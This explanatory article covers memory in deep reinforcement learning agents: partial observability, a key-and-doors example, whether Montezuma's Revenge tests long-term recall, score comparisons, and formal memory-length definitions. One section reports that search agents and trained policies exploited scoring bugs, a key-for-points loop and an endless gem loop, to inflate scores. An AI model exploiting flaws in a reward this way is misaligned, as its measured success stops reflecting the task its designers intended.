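# Memory in deep reinforcement learning agents: what long tasks require and how recall is tested

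## How a learning agent works and what memory means for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that learns is a neural network with many layers. Such agents often see only part of their surroundings. For example, a robot's camera points one way, and a player in a maze sees one corridor at a time. To act well, they then have to carry information from earlier moments to later decisions. Researchers call this ability memory, though they also use the word for a couple of other things.

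### Observation, action, reward

At each step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$, such as an image, and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$, which is a single number, and the next observation. An episode is one run from the starting position to a natural end, such as the end of a game. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

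Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

$T$ is the step at which the episode ends, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it lies 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it lies 17 steps ahead, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. On long tasks, discounting has a much larger effect. With the same $\gamma$, a reward of 1 that lies 500 steps ahead is worth less than 0.007. The discount factor can also be read as an assumption that the episode will end at any given step with probability $1-\gamma$, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ gives an expected length of about 100 steps.

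Many agents learn by estimating returns. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, outputs an estimate of the return after each available action. After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action slightly towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate at the next step. This works because $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. It is also slow because information about a reward moves back through the preceding steps one at a time, as Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) note in *Neural Episodic Control*.

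### Atari games and the stack of frames

Much of the field's early evidence comes from old video games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented software that uses an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, to turn each game into a standard learning problem. An observation is one screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high. There are 18 joystick actions, and the reward is typically the change in score between frames. They wanted games that were varied enough to support claims of general ability, interesting enough to resemble problems an agent might meet in practice, and made by outsiders so that experimenters could not tailor the tasks to their own methods. The emulator can also run 6,000 frames a second, compared with the console's 60, so a hundred hours of play fit into one.

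DQN was the first deep network to do well on these games. Mnih and colleagues used the same design and settings for seven of them, and the agent beat earlier learning methods on six and an expert human player on three.

A single screen of Pong, a table-tennis game, shows the ball and the paddles but not which way the ball is moving, which the player needs to know to place the paddle. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, use this as their standard example of missing information. Mnih and colleagues gave DQN the last four frames at once, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so that the network could work out direction and speed from successive positions. This technique, called frame stacking, is still part of the ordinary preparation of Atari images in Bista's 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

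Agents of this type commonly choose an action on every fourth frame, so a stack of four frames covers about a quarter of a second of play, and the agent sees nothing older. For most of the benchmark that seems to be enough. Hausknecht and Stone considered 49 Atari games and could not identify one in which the last four frames left the situation unclear. They judged this by inspection, and games with many rooms may be exceptions, since a game such as Montezuma's Revenge shows only one room at a time. However, Pritzel and colleagues also report that adding a learned memory to A3C, another well-known agent, made no significant difference to its Atari scores. A high score on stacked Atari frames is therefore poor evidence that an agent remembers anything.

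### When one observation is not enough

The theory distinguishes two kinds of decision process. The fully observed kind, the Markov decision process (MDP), has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, a reward function $R(s_t, a_t)$ and a discount factor, and the agent sees the state $s_t$ itself. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, knowing earlier ones doesn't help predict what happens next. The best policy can therefore choose actions from the current state alone, so the agent doesn't need memory.

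A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of possible observations $\Omega$ and a rule $O(o_t \mid s_t)$ that produces each observation from a state the agent never sees directly. Different states can look alike. In Murphy's example, an image of a door might come from many different places, each of which calls for a different action. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe partial observability in terms of prediction. Under partial observability, predicting the next reward and observation from the whole episode so far gives a different result from predicting them from the latest step alone. The earlier steps improve the prediction, so they may also improve the agent's decision.

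Everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode is the history, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$. In principle there is an ideal way to use it: compute the probability of every possible hidden state given $h_t$, and update those probabilities by Bayes' rule at each step. This requires knowledge of the environment's rules, and even with that knowledge the computation is hopeless for most problems of any size. So agents learn a summary instead. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

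$$m_t = f(h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is the memory state and $f$ is a function that the agent learns along with its policy. Because the history keeps growing, it is often more practical to compute each memory state from the previous one, $m_{t+1} = U(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. Frame stacking fits the same scheme: it is a fixed $f$ that keeps four observations and drops the rest.

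No choice of $f$ can supply a fact that the agent never observed. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Battleship on a 5 by 5 grid, where the agent observes only whether its last shot hit. An agent with perfect memory would have a complete chart of its hits and misses but still not know where the remaining ships are. The fair target for a memory is therefore the score of an agent that has this chart. The score of an agent that can see the ships is an upper limit, which is often unreachable.

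Most current agents learn $f$ with one of two network designs. A recurrent network carries forward a fixed-size internal state and updates it at every step. The most familiar form, the long short-term memory (LSTM), has learned gates that control what the state keeps and drops. A transformer weights stored past steps by relevance, and the number of steps it can use at once is its context window. Suppose an agent must recall a cue, an early observation that it needs later to choose correctly. A recurrent network can recall the cue after any number of steps, provided the information has survived every update since. A basic transformer keeps the cue intact until the window moves past it, and then loses it.

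### Three things called memory

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a collection of small diagnostic experiments, says that nearly everyone finds the concept of memory intuitive but that it is hard to define rigorously. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) argue that loose use of the term has led to mistaken claims about what particular agents can remember. The term is used for at least three different things.

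Training leaves one kind of memory in an agent's weights. An agent that has run the same maze ten thousand times can head straight for the exit without recalling anything from the current run. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe an extreme case in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. The Atari emulator was deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same outcome, and an agent could score highly by memorising one good sequence of actions without responding to the screen. Machado and colleagues therefore recommended adding randomness to the games.

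Memory can also mean stored past experience. DQN keeps its most recent million frames in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. This lets it reuse each experience and avoid training on frames in sequence, where each closely resembles the last. DQN uses the buffer only for training, not for choosing actions.

Within-episode memory is information that the policy carries from earlier to later steps of an episode. The agent in *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (2019) has two forms of it, an LSTM and a separate store of past moments that starts each episode empty. Agents need this kind of memory when the environment is partially observable.

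A test that separates memory within an episode from what an agent stores in its weights or replay buffer needs a fact that changes from episode to episode. An experiment in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* uses a single random bit, which the agent sees at the first step and has to report later. DQN has trained weights and a replay buffer, but it learns nothing once it must hold the bit for more than one step. Its weights cannot contain the answer, because the bit is drawn again each episode.

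The agent of Pritzel and colleagues is harder to classify because it consults a large store whenever it acts. The store holds up to 500,000 entries per action and persists across episodes. The agent looks up entries by their similarity to the current observation and uses them to estimate how much reward each action will bring, based on situations that looked similar. It would get the same estimates at two moments with identical screens, even if different events had led up to them. The store speeds up learning, as intended, but does little for an agent that needs to know what happened two minutes ago.

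### A key and two doors

Long tasks tend to combine the difficulties of exploration, credit assignment and recall. An invented example includes all three. The agent starts in a room with a key on a high ledge. The key is randomly red or blue in each episode, and once the agent picks it up, it goes into a bag and is no longer visible on the screen. A 400-step corridor leads from the room to a red door and a blue door, which both stay locked for an agent without a key. An agent with the key receives the task's only reward, 1, for opening the matching door. If it tries the other door, the episode ends.

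Exploration means trying unfamiliar actions and places to find rewards. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If reaching the ledge takes ten particular moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. The agent has no reward to learn from until it has opened the right door at least once. This problem arises when rewards are sparse, meaning that they arrive rarely, often after hundreds of actions. A common remedy is a novelty bonus, an extra reward that the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar situations.

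Suppose the agent does reach the reward by luck. It took over 400 actions to get there, most of them irrelevant, and it has to learn that picking up the key was one that mattered. Working out which earlier actions led to a later reward is called credit assignment. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward is worth only about 0.018 at the moment of the pickup, and an agent that learns by one-step updates has to pass even this small signal back through the whole corridor.

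The agent needs memory at the doors, where the screen looks the same whichever key is in the bag. A memoryless agent, which acts only on the current observation, will choose correctly half the time no matter how long it trains.

Small changes to the task can separate its difficulties. If the key's colour stays visible in a corner of the screen, the agent has nothing to recall, but the key is still as hard to reach and the reward comes just as late. If the agent instead receives the key at the start and a conveyor belt carries the agent to the doors, exploration is trivial and the reward immediately follows the choice of door, so the only remaining difficulty is remembering the key's colour for 400 steps.

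The random colour is essential to the example, because published tasks with keys and doors often need much less recall than they seem to. In the Key-to-Door task, as *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) describes it, the agent can pick up a key, then spends a phase collecting apples for small rewards, and finally reaches a door that gives a reward of 5 if it took the key. The agent doesn't need to remember whether it has the key, because it loses nothing by trying the door. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) uses a version with 90 steps of apples, in which the observation also shows whether the agent has the key. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) therefore rate Key-to-Door as a long credit assignment problem whose best policy needs only a short memory.

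Experiments also separate exploration from credit assignment. *Contrastive Retrospection* (2022) reports a test with one or more keys and a long wait after each. An agent with a type of novelty bonus that copes with the sparse rewards of Montezuma's Revenge solved the task with one key but failed as the number of keys grew. The waits were designed to defeat one-step updates, so the test favours methods built for long delays, including the paper's own. Still, the failure is hard to explain by poor exploration alone.

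Researchers disagree about whether recall and credit assignment deserve separate names. Cherepanov and colleagues treat them as one, since both connect events that lie far apart in time. Ni and colleagues keep them apart, and the two altered versions of the key task support them. Keeping the colour visible removes the need for recall but still delays the reward, while the conveyor belt requires recall but rewards the agent's only real decision immediately. Ni and colleagues concede that the two are loosely intertwined, because what is worth remembering depends on later rewards. On the conveyor belt, for example, the network must learn to store a colour at the first step to make its decision well, but the only evidence that the colour matters arrives 400 steps later.

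## What Montezuma's Revenge requires and what agents' scores on it show

Montezuma's Revenge came out for the Atari 2600 in 1984. The player steers an explorer, Panama Joe, through an underground maze of rooms in search of keys, jewels and tools. DQN did well on many Atari games but averaged zero points on this one. The game's rules and agents' scores suggest that it mostly tests things other than long-term memory, though people often cite it as a test of long-term memory because the player sees one room at a time and opens doors with keys from rooms far away.

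### The first room

Joe starts on a platform at the top of the room, and the first reward is a key on a ledge across from him. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) breaks the route to the key into five stages: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a rolling skull and up a third ladder. A bad fall or a touch from the skull costs a life. Taking the key earns 100 points. Joe then has to return to the top of the room, which has a locked door on either side. Opening one earns 300 points and uses up the key.

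Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, put the trip to the key at about 70 decisions. The chance that random play completes it is the product of the chances of its stages:

$$p(\text{key}) = p(\text{ladder 1}) \cdot p(\text{rope}) \cdot p(\text{ladder 2}) \cdot p(\text{skull}) \cdot p(\text{ladder 3})$$

If each stage went right one time in ten, one attempt in 100,000 would reach the key.

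Published figures for random play differ a little. Salimans and Chen report that it earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, report that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. The key is the first reward available, so the figures for the first reward and the key describe the same event, and they are consistent given how rounded they are. "Step" is also ambiguous, because agents usually repeat each chosen action for four frames. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, warn that reports often leave it unclear whether they count frames or decisions, which can change a figure by a factor of four.

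Random play picks up the key about once every half a million decisions. A standard training run in Burda and colleagues' experiments covers 1.97 billion frames, or about 490 million decisions, so random play alone would pick up the key roughly a thousand times. They conclude that early deep agents' failure to get out of the first room reliably is not necessarily a failure of exploration. An agent also has to learn from its rare successes, and a replay buffer of a million frames, like DQN's, would hold only a couple of them at a time. Several later agents reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method.

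### Four keys and six doors

The first level has 24 rooms arranged in a triangle. Joe starts near the top and has to reach a treasure room at the bottom left. Some rooms are dark unless he has found a torch. Burda and colleagues explain why the level is hard to finish. It has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. The last room lies behind two doors, so Joe has to reach those doors with two keys, having walked past others he could have opened for an immediate reward.

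Lintunen and Machado use the map to work out the level's minimum requirements. Joe must collect at least three of the four keys, keep two of them until the third-to-last room, and visit at least 15 rooms. Lintunen and Machado do not measure how their own agent uses its keys.

If opening any door earns 300 points, Joe gets 1,200 points for four keys wherever he uses them. Using them early earns the points sooner but keeps him from reaching the treasure room, where each gem is worth 1,000 points, and every level after it. An agent that discounts later rewards favors the nearer doors. Burda and colleagues, like many others, make this worse by clipping each reward to the range from −1 to 1, so a key, a door and a 1,000-point gem all count the same in training.

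To choose well at a door, an agent needs to know which door it is facing and how many keys it holds. The screen shows both, so the agent doesn't have to recall anything. It does have to learn that opening this door now will lose it a much larger reward several rooms later. That is a credit assignment problem, and also an exploration problem, since the agent can't learn the value of saving keys until it has saved them at least once. Burda and colleagues observed that their agent only rarely stumbled on this strategy.

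A player who waits can collect more than four keys, because the key in the first room comes back after a while. Salimans and Chen didn't know this until their trained agent made use of it.

### What the screen leaves out

The screen shows the current room, Joe, his enemies, the score and the items he is carrying. Burda and colleagues note that it doesn't show where Joe's keys came from, how many he has already used, or which doors he has opened. The game is therefore partially observable by the definition in the previous section. A good player may not need those facts, though, because the map is identical in every game and training can store it in the agent's weights.

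A key opens the same doors wherever Joe found it. Remembering where each key came from could help an agent work out which rooms still contain one, but a policy that follows the same route every time collects its keys in the same order, so it can usually infer this from the current room and the number of keys Joe is holding.

Knowing how many keys have been used would help a player who was planning from scratch which doors to open. A trained policy doesn't need this count, only fixed responses to particular rooms, such as opening the door on the right in one and ignoring the door in another.

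Joe can see which doors in his own room are open. The state of a distant door matters only when he is choosing a way to go, and a policy with a settled route has opened the same doors each time it reaches that point, so it doesn't need to remember them. An agent can also collect the returning key without remembering when it last took it. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes high-scoring policies that go back and forth between the first room and the one next door until the key is there.

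This argument is weak where the route crosses a room more than once. Joe may pass through a room on his way to fetch something and again on his way back, and the two screens can look almost the same even though he needs to go in different directions. Mhammedi and Cohan dealt with this by giving their policy the frame at which it last received a reward, in addition to the usual last four frames. Such rooms do require recall, though remembering one frame seems to meet much of that need.

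Randomness can also make memory useful. An agent that has strayed from its usual route may face a combination of keys and open doors that its learned behavior doesn't fit, and a record of the episode would then help. Laser gates and vanishing bridges also run on cycles, and four frames cover too little time to show where a gate is in its cycle, so the agent needs memory of a few seconds at most.

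However, the score display carries some information about the past. It changes with every reward, so the same room looks slightly different after Joe has picked something up elsewhere. It is unclear how much agents rely on this, but Lintunen and Machado found that their agent's learned features respond to parts of the on-screen display, as well as to keys, doors, skulls and laser gates.

### Random network distillation

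The nearest thing to a controlled test of memory on this game is a side experiment in Burda and colleagues' paper, whose main subject is a novelty bonus called random network distillation (RND). It uses two networks. One, $f$, has random weights that never change. The other, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce the output of $f$ on the screens that the agent visits. Its error is small on screens like those it has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the bonus:

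$$i_t = \lVert \hat f(o_{t+1}) - f(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The output of $f$ depends only on the screen, so chance events in the game can't keep the error high forever. A rival bonus rewards errors in predicting the next screen, which chance events can keep high. Burda and colleagues trained with sticky actions, where the emulator repeats the previous action a quarter of the time instead of following the agent's choice. An agent at the edge of a room then can't predict whether its next step will carry it across. With the rival bonus, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points, the value of the first key and one door.

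Because $\hat f$ keeps learning across episodes, its weights amount to a record of everything the agent has seen in training. This record affects the agent only through the bonus, and the policy has no access to it when choosing an action.

When Burda and colleagues switched off the game's rewards, agents that pursued only a bonus for novelty still found more than half the rooms on the level. In the best setting, one run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs had a best score of 6,700. New rooms lie behind locked doors, so an agent looking for them picks up keys and points along the way.

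In the main experiments the agent estimated two returns, one for the game's rewards and one for the bonus, and added them. Each return could then have its own discount factor, and the bonus return could continue past the end of a game, so that losing all its lives in a risky attempt didn't remove the value of what the agent might discover afterwards. Training used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts the policy directly. Without the bonus, PPO averaged 2,497 points.

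Burda and colleagues compared two kinds of policy. The feedforward policy received only the last four frames. The recurrent policy received the same frames, carried an internal state from step to step, and had about the same number of weights. They expected the recurrent policy to do better because the game is partially observable, but with both discount factors at 0.99, it did worse and its results varied more from run to run.

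Raising the discount factor to 0.999 for the game's rewards, which gives more weight to rewards hundreds of steps away, greatly improved the feedforward policy. Raising it for the bonus as well made the results worse. With 0.999 for rewards and 0.99 for the bonus, the recurrent policy this time outperformed the feedforward one at all three training scales, which used 32, 128 and 1,024 copies of the game in parallel.

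Its average score was 8,152 in the standard comparison with other methods and 10,070 with 1,024 copies of the game. An average human player scores 4,753. One of the runs with 1,024 copies averaged 14,415. A smaller but longer experiment averaged 7,570, and one of its runs visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once.

These results are noisy. Burda and colleagues trained the best feedforward setting twice, first with five runs and then with ten, and got very different averages. They had changed their code in between, which may explain part of the gap. They also point to all-or-nothing choices, such as leaving the first room by the left door or the right, that can decide the outcome of a whole run. Comparing two designs reliably on this game therefore takes many runs.

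The recurrent policy's lead at the higher discount factor suggests that memory helps somewhat in the game. An agent with a short horizon gains little from using what it remembers, which would explain why the lead appears only at 0.999. But the experiment doesn't show what the internal state contained. It could have recorded which doors the agent had opened, or only the timing of a laser gate. Training also used stretches of 128 steps, less than nine seconds of play, so it did not directly teach the network to retain information for minutes.

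### From zero to human level

Nearly all the agents that set new records on Montezuma's Revenge after DQN did so by remembering more. Most of them used the added memory to guide exploration and did not include it in the policy's input.

The first big step came in 2016 with *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, by a team led by Marc Bellemare. In a small maze, an agent can count its visits to each square and give itself a bonus that shrinks as the count grows, but in an Atari game almost every screen is new in some detail, so the counts would stay near zero. Bellemare's team trained a model to estimate how probable each screen was, given the screens so far, and derived a "pseudo-count" from how much that estimate rose after they trained the model on that screen once more. A screen that resembles familiar ones gets a high count even on its first appearance. With this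 bonus, a DQN agent that still took only four frames as input averaged about 3,700 points, and in its best run it found 15 rooms and scored 6,600.

In 2018, Salimans and Chen removed most of the need for exploration instead. They recorded a single game of about 15 minutes, scoring 71,500 points with a tool that let them rewind their mistakes. They started training the agent near the end of this recording. Once at least a fifth of its attempts matched the recorded score from there, they moved the starting point a little earlier, and repeated this until it reached the beginning of the game. In the first room, the agent learned to jump to the key from right beside it, then from halfway up the last ladder, then from the far side of the skull. On a toy problem that requires $N$ correct moves in a row, this method cut the training time from exponential in $N$ to quadratic.

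After about 50 billion frames, the agent scored 74,500 without a recurrent network. Its policy used a fixed window of recent frames, at most about 30 steps long judging by the layer sizes. However, the game was close to deterministic in this test, so the weights could have stored much of the route as a sequence of moves. With sticky actions, the average score fell to about 10,000, but a policy with a few seconds of memory still roughly matched the best RND agents.

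### Go-Explore's archive

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that agents guided by novelty bonuses can forget regions they haven't finished exploring. A bonus runs out as the agent collects it, so an agent that explores half of one region and then switches to another may have no bonus left to lead it back. Further training may also have overwritten its ability to reach the first region. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an explicit archive of the places it has reached.

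Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens with identical images as the same place, or "cell". For each cell, it stores a saved state of the emulator, the actions that led there and the score so far. It then picks a cell, preferring those it has visited less, restores the saved game and plays 100 random steps, repeating the previous action 95% of the time. It adds new cells and better routes to old ones to its archive, and uses no neural network in this phase.

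Over 1.2 billion frames, 57 out of 100 runs got through the first level. Ecoffet and colleagues then used the best recorded routes as demonstrations and trained a network with Salimans and Chen's backward method, this time adding randomness. The resulting policies averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for human experts. They played from the screen, without the archive. They had a recurrent layer, but nobody knows how much they used it. Ecoffet and colleagues point out, in discussing another game, Pitfall, that backward training starts the agent mid-game without the history of earlier rooms, which makes it hard to learn to store anything from them.

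A second version gave the archive hand-coded knowledge of the game. Each cell now recorded Joe's position, the room, the level and the rooms where he had found the keys he was holding. The screen doesn't show where the keys came from. The final policies, which again received only the screen as input, averaged 666,474. The gain can't be credited to the key records alone, because the position, room and level information changed at the same time, and the demonstrations now reached the end of level 3.

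These policies also show how repetitive the game is. Its levels are nearly identical from level 3 on, and networks trained on routes through the first three went on to complete about 50 on average. In the best run, the agent completed 1,441 levels and scored 18 million before losing its last life.

### Novelty memory within an episode

Agent57, which Badia and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2020, was the first agent to beat the average human on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored 9,352 after 90 billion frames. It combines an RND bonus with a second bonus from a memory that lasts one episode.

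During the episode, the agent stores a compressed description of each screen it sees. Training shapes these descriptions to keep what the agent's actions can influence and ignore the rest. The agent compares each new screen with its closest matches in the store and receives a larger bonus the less the screen resembles them. The store starts each episode empty, so a room the agent has seen in a thousand earlier games still earns a bonus on the first visit in this one, and the agent keeps a reason to explore the whole map. The RND part, which fades slowly over all of training, increases this bonus for screens the agent has rarely seen across episodes.

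The store is a within-episode memory, but the policy can't search it. The policy is an LSTM, trained on longer stretches of play than its predecessors, and all it receives from the store is the size of the latest bonus. The policy needs memory for a reason that has little to do with keys and doors. The bonus makes the value of entering a room depend on whether the agent has already been there in this episode, which the screen doesn't show, so the task is more partially observable than the game itself.

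Kapturowski and colleagues introduced MEME, Agent57's successor, in 2022. It keeps the same kind of bonus and a recurrent policy but learns much faster, and it reached 12,437 points after 1 billion frames. Mhammedi and Cohan list its score with sticky actions as 9,429, so part of the higher score seems to depend on the game being predictable.

### Results from 2026

Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns from one copy of the game and explores with skills it discovers itself. These skills are called options, and each is a small policy that takes over for several steps until it ends. Wayfarer first learns features of the screen that change slowly during play, such as which side of a bottleneck Joe is on. For each of five such features, it trains one option to increase the feature and another to decrease it. Following an option carries Joe across a room or down a ladder, whereas random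 single moves would leave him near the start. A handful of options from the first room are enough to reach the key, so the agent has fewer decisions to credit for reaching it.

With a discount factor of 0.99, Wayfarer averaged 4,187 over five runs after 200 million frames, and its median was 5,108. A variant of Wayfarer that kept the network from gradually slowing its own learning passed 7,000. Also after 200 million frames, the general-purpose agent DreamerV3 averaged 1,829, and Rainbow, an improved DQN, averaged 40. When Wayfarer acts, its only memory is the stack of recent frames, which covers about a quarter of a second, yet a typical run beats the average human. Lintunen and Machado name a longer memory as one clear way to extend the agent, but they haven't tested whether it would help on this game.

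Mhammedi and Cohan's method scores far higher, though it relies on saving and restoring the game during training, as Go-Explore does. Their search runs 128 copies of the game in four groups. Each copy picks a random action and mostly repeats it for 5 to 15 steps. Copies that lose a life restart from the surviving copy with the highest score in their group. Ties go to the copy whose screen has the largest RND error, a measure of novelty. Most moves earn nothing, so ties are common and RND error often decides which copy is chosen. When Mhammedi and Cohan replaced RND error with a random choice among the survivors, the search failed to complete even the first level.

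Over 100 runs of 400 million frames each, the search found routes worth 98,249 points on average. Backward training on these routes, for another 15 to 20 billion frames, produced policies that averaged 196,312 points with sticky actions. Scores across the ten training runs ranged from 130,501 to 263,111. The policy has no access to the tree of saved games that the search keeps. It also has no recurrent layer, and its input is only the last four frames and the frame of its latest reward.

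| Agent | Average score | Memory that guides exploration or training | What the policy has when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | Replay buffer | Four frames |
| DQN with pseudo-counts | about 3,700 | Model of how common each screen is | Four frames |
| RND | 8,152; 10,070 at the largest scale | Weights of the predicting network | Four frames and a recurrent state |
| Training from one demonstration | 74,500; about 10,000 with sticky actions | One recorded human game | A short window of frames |
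| Go-Explore, no game knowledge | 43,763 | Archive of saved games | The screen and a recurrent layer |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | Novelty store for each episode, plus RND | A recurrent state and the latest bonus |
| MEME | 12,437; 9,429 with sticky actions | As for Agent57 | As for Agent57 |
| Wayfarer | 4,187 | Replay buffer and learned options | Stacked recent frames |
| Uncertainty-guided tree search | 196,312 | Tree of saved games, plus RND | Four frames and the frame of the last reward |

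### Bugs that inflate the score

While testing their search, Mhammedi and Cohan found an undocumented scoring bug. Each level has a middle room with a torch and a rolling skull. If Joe jumps left from the right-hand rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points, as though he had opened a door. Because the key keeps returning to the first room, Joe can repeat this for endless points without making progress. A search that favours the highest score will get stuck in this loop.

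Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a filter that recognises the room and the jump and treats any copy that earns points this way as dead. As they describe it, the filter applies to the search. They later trained the policies on the game's ordinary rewards, and their check on final scores is for a different bug, so the average of 196,312 could include some points from the loop, though they don't say that it does. They attribute the especially high scores to policies that wait for the first-room key and so finish levels faster.

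The other, older bug is in the treasure room, where a particular sequence of moves lets Joe stay indefinitely and keep collecting gems worth 1,000 points each. In Ecoffet and colleagues' experiments without game knowledge, the highest-scoring route exploited this bug in 51 of the 57 runs that finished the first level. Ecoffet and colleagues removed such routes before training their policies. Mhammedi and Cohan discard any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000.

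A score on this game is therefore hard to interpret without a count of rooms or levels. Go-Explore's best run scored 18 million points over 1,441 levels, or roughly 12,500 per level. By that measure, RND, Agent57 and MEME were mostly still on the first level, even though they scored well above the average human. Scores in the hundreds of thousands should mean that an agent has completed many levels, but a policy that had found one of the loops could reach such scores on the first level.

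High scores don't prove that an agent has learned to save keys, either. Mhammedi and Cohan's search always chooses the copy with more points, so it probably uses keys as soon as it can. It can replace them with the key that returns.

### Is it a test of long-term recall?

The common claim that Montezuma's Revenge requires long-term memory seems to confuse remembering old information with planning for distant consequences. The game requires a lot of planning. To finish the first level, the agent must give up points now for access to rooms it may never have seen, and raising the discount factor for the game's rewards made a large difference in Burda and colleagues' experiments. The agent has much less to remember, because the key count is on the screen and the map never changes.

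The scores fit this reading. Policies with little or no recurrent memory have beaten the average human by a wide margin once a person or a search procedure had found a good route for them to learn from. The difficulty of finding that route held agents back for years. The evidence for recall is the recurrent policy's lead at the higher discount factor and the extra frame in Mhammedi and Cohan's policies, but neither isolates recall of distant events. Mhammedi and Cohan's ablations concern the search, so they don't show how much the policies would lose without that frame.

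Small changes would make the game a much better memory test. If the keys moved to different rooms each time the game was played, and each key opened only one door, an agent would have to remember what it had seen and where.

Mhammedi and Cohan's policies for Pitfall, another Atari game with sparse rewards, see only the last four frames but average 101,972 points, close to the most the game allows. Many of the game's 255 rooms look almost the same but call for different actions, so the unmodified game seems more likely to require memory than Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that this similarity was why they couldn't train a network on their full-length routes. Pitfall displays a countdown clock throughout, which a well-trained policy may be able to use to estimate where it is on its route.

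## Measuring how much memory a task requires

The argument that Montezuma's Revenge needs little recall relied on details of that game's map and screen. Ni and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any task, so they defined two quantities. Memory length is how many recent steps an agent must know to act or predict as well as it could with the whole history. Credit assignment length is how many steps pass before the better action starts to produce a higher total reward. Both are counted in steps, so a designer can build a task that is long in one and short in the other.

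### Four memory lengths

Steps run from 1 to $T$. The history up to step $t$ is $h_{1:t}$, and its last $n$ steps are $h_{t-n+1:t}$. The current observation counts as one of the $n$, so a length of 1 means the agent needs no memory.

The reward memory length, $m_{\text{reward}}$, is the smallest $n$ for which the last $n$ steps predict the next reward as well as the whole history does:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid a_t, h_{t-n+1:t}] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid a_t, h_{1:t}]$$

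The transition memory length, $m_{\text{transit}}$, is the smallest $n$ such that earlier steps don't change the probabilities of the next observation, $o_{t+1}$, once the last $n$ steps and the current action are known. This has to hold at every step, for every history and every action.

Those two lengths are properties of the task, while the policy memory length, $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi)$, is a property of a policy. It is the smallest $n$ for which the last $n$ steps determine the probabilities of the policy's next action. A transformer with a window of 1,000 steps whose actions depend only on the last two has a policy memory length of 2. The value memory length, $l_{\text{value}}(\pi)$, is the smallest $n$ for which the last $n$ steps predict the return after each action as accurately as the whole history does.

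What a designer usually wants to know is the policy memory length of the best policy, but computing it directly means finding the best policy first. Ni and colleagues prove an upper limit that depends only on the rules of the task:

$$l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \le l_{\text{value}}(\pi^*) \le \max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{transit}})$$

Here $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, and if there are several, one with the shortest policy memory length.

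The proof has two parts. An action's value is the sum of the expected rewards that follow it, and predicting those takes three things: the reward rule, the transition rule and the policy's later actions. The policy's next action depends on $l_{\text{mem}}$ steps, but one of them is the step still to come, so only $l_{\text{mem}} - 1$ of them lie in the history so far. Therefore

$$l_{\text{value}}(\pi) \le \max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{transit}}, l_{\text{mem}}(\pi) - 1)$$

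The other part shows that $l_{\text{mem}} \le l_{\text{value}}$. If the last $n$ steps are enough to know every action's value, they are also enough to pick the action with the highest value, and a policy that does so is at least as good as the original. The optimal policy with the shortest memory therefore needs no more steps of history than its values do. Together, the two parts imply that $l_{\text{mem}}$ is at most the largest of $m_{\text{reward}}$, $m_{\text{transit}}$ and $l_{\text{mem}} - 1$. Since $l_{\text{mem}}$ cannot be at most $l_{\text{mem}} - 1$, it is at most the larger of $m_{\text{reward}}$ and $m_{\text{transit}}$.

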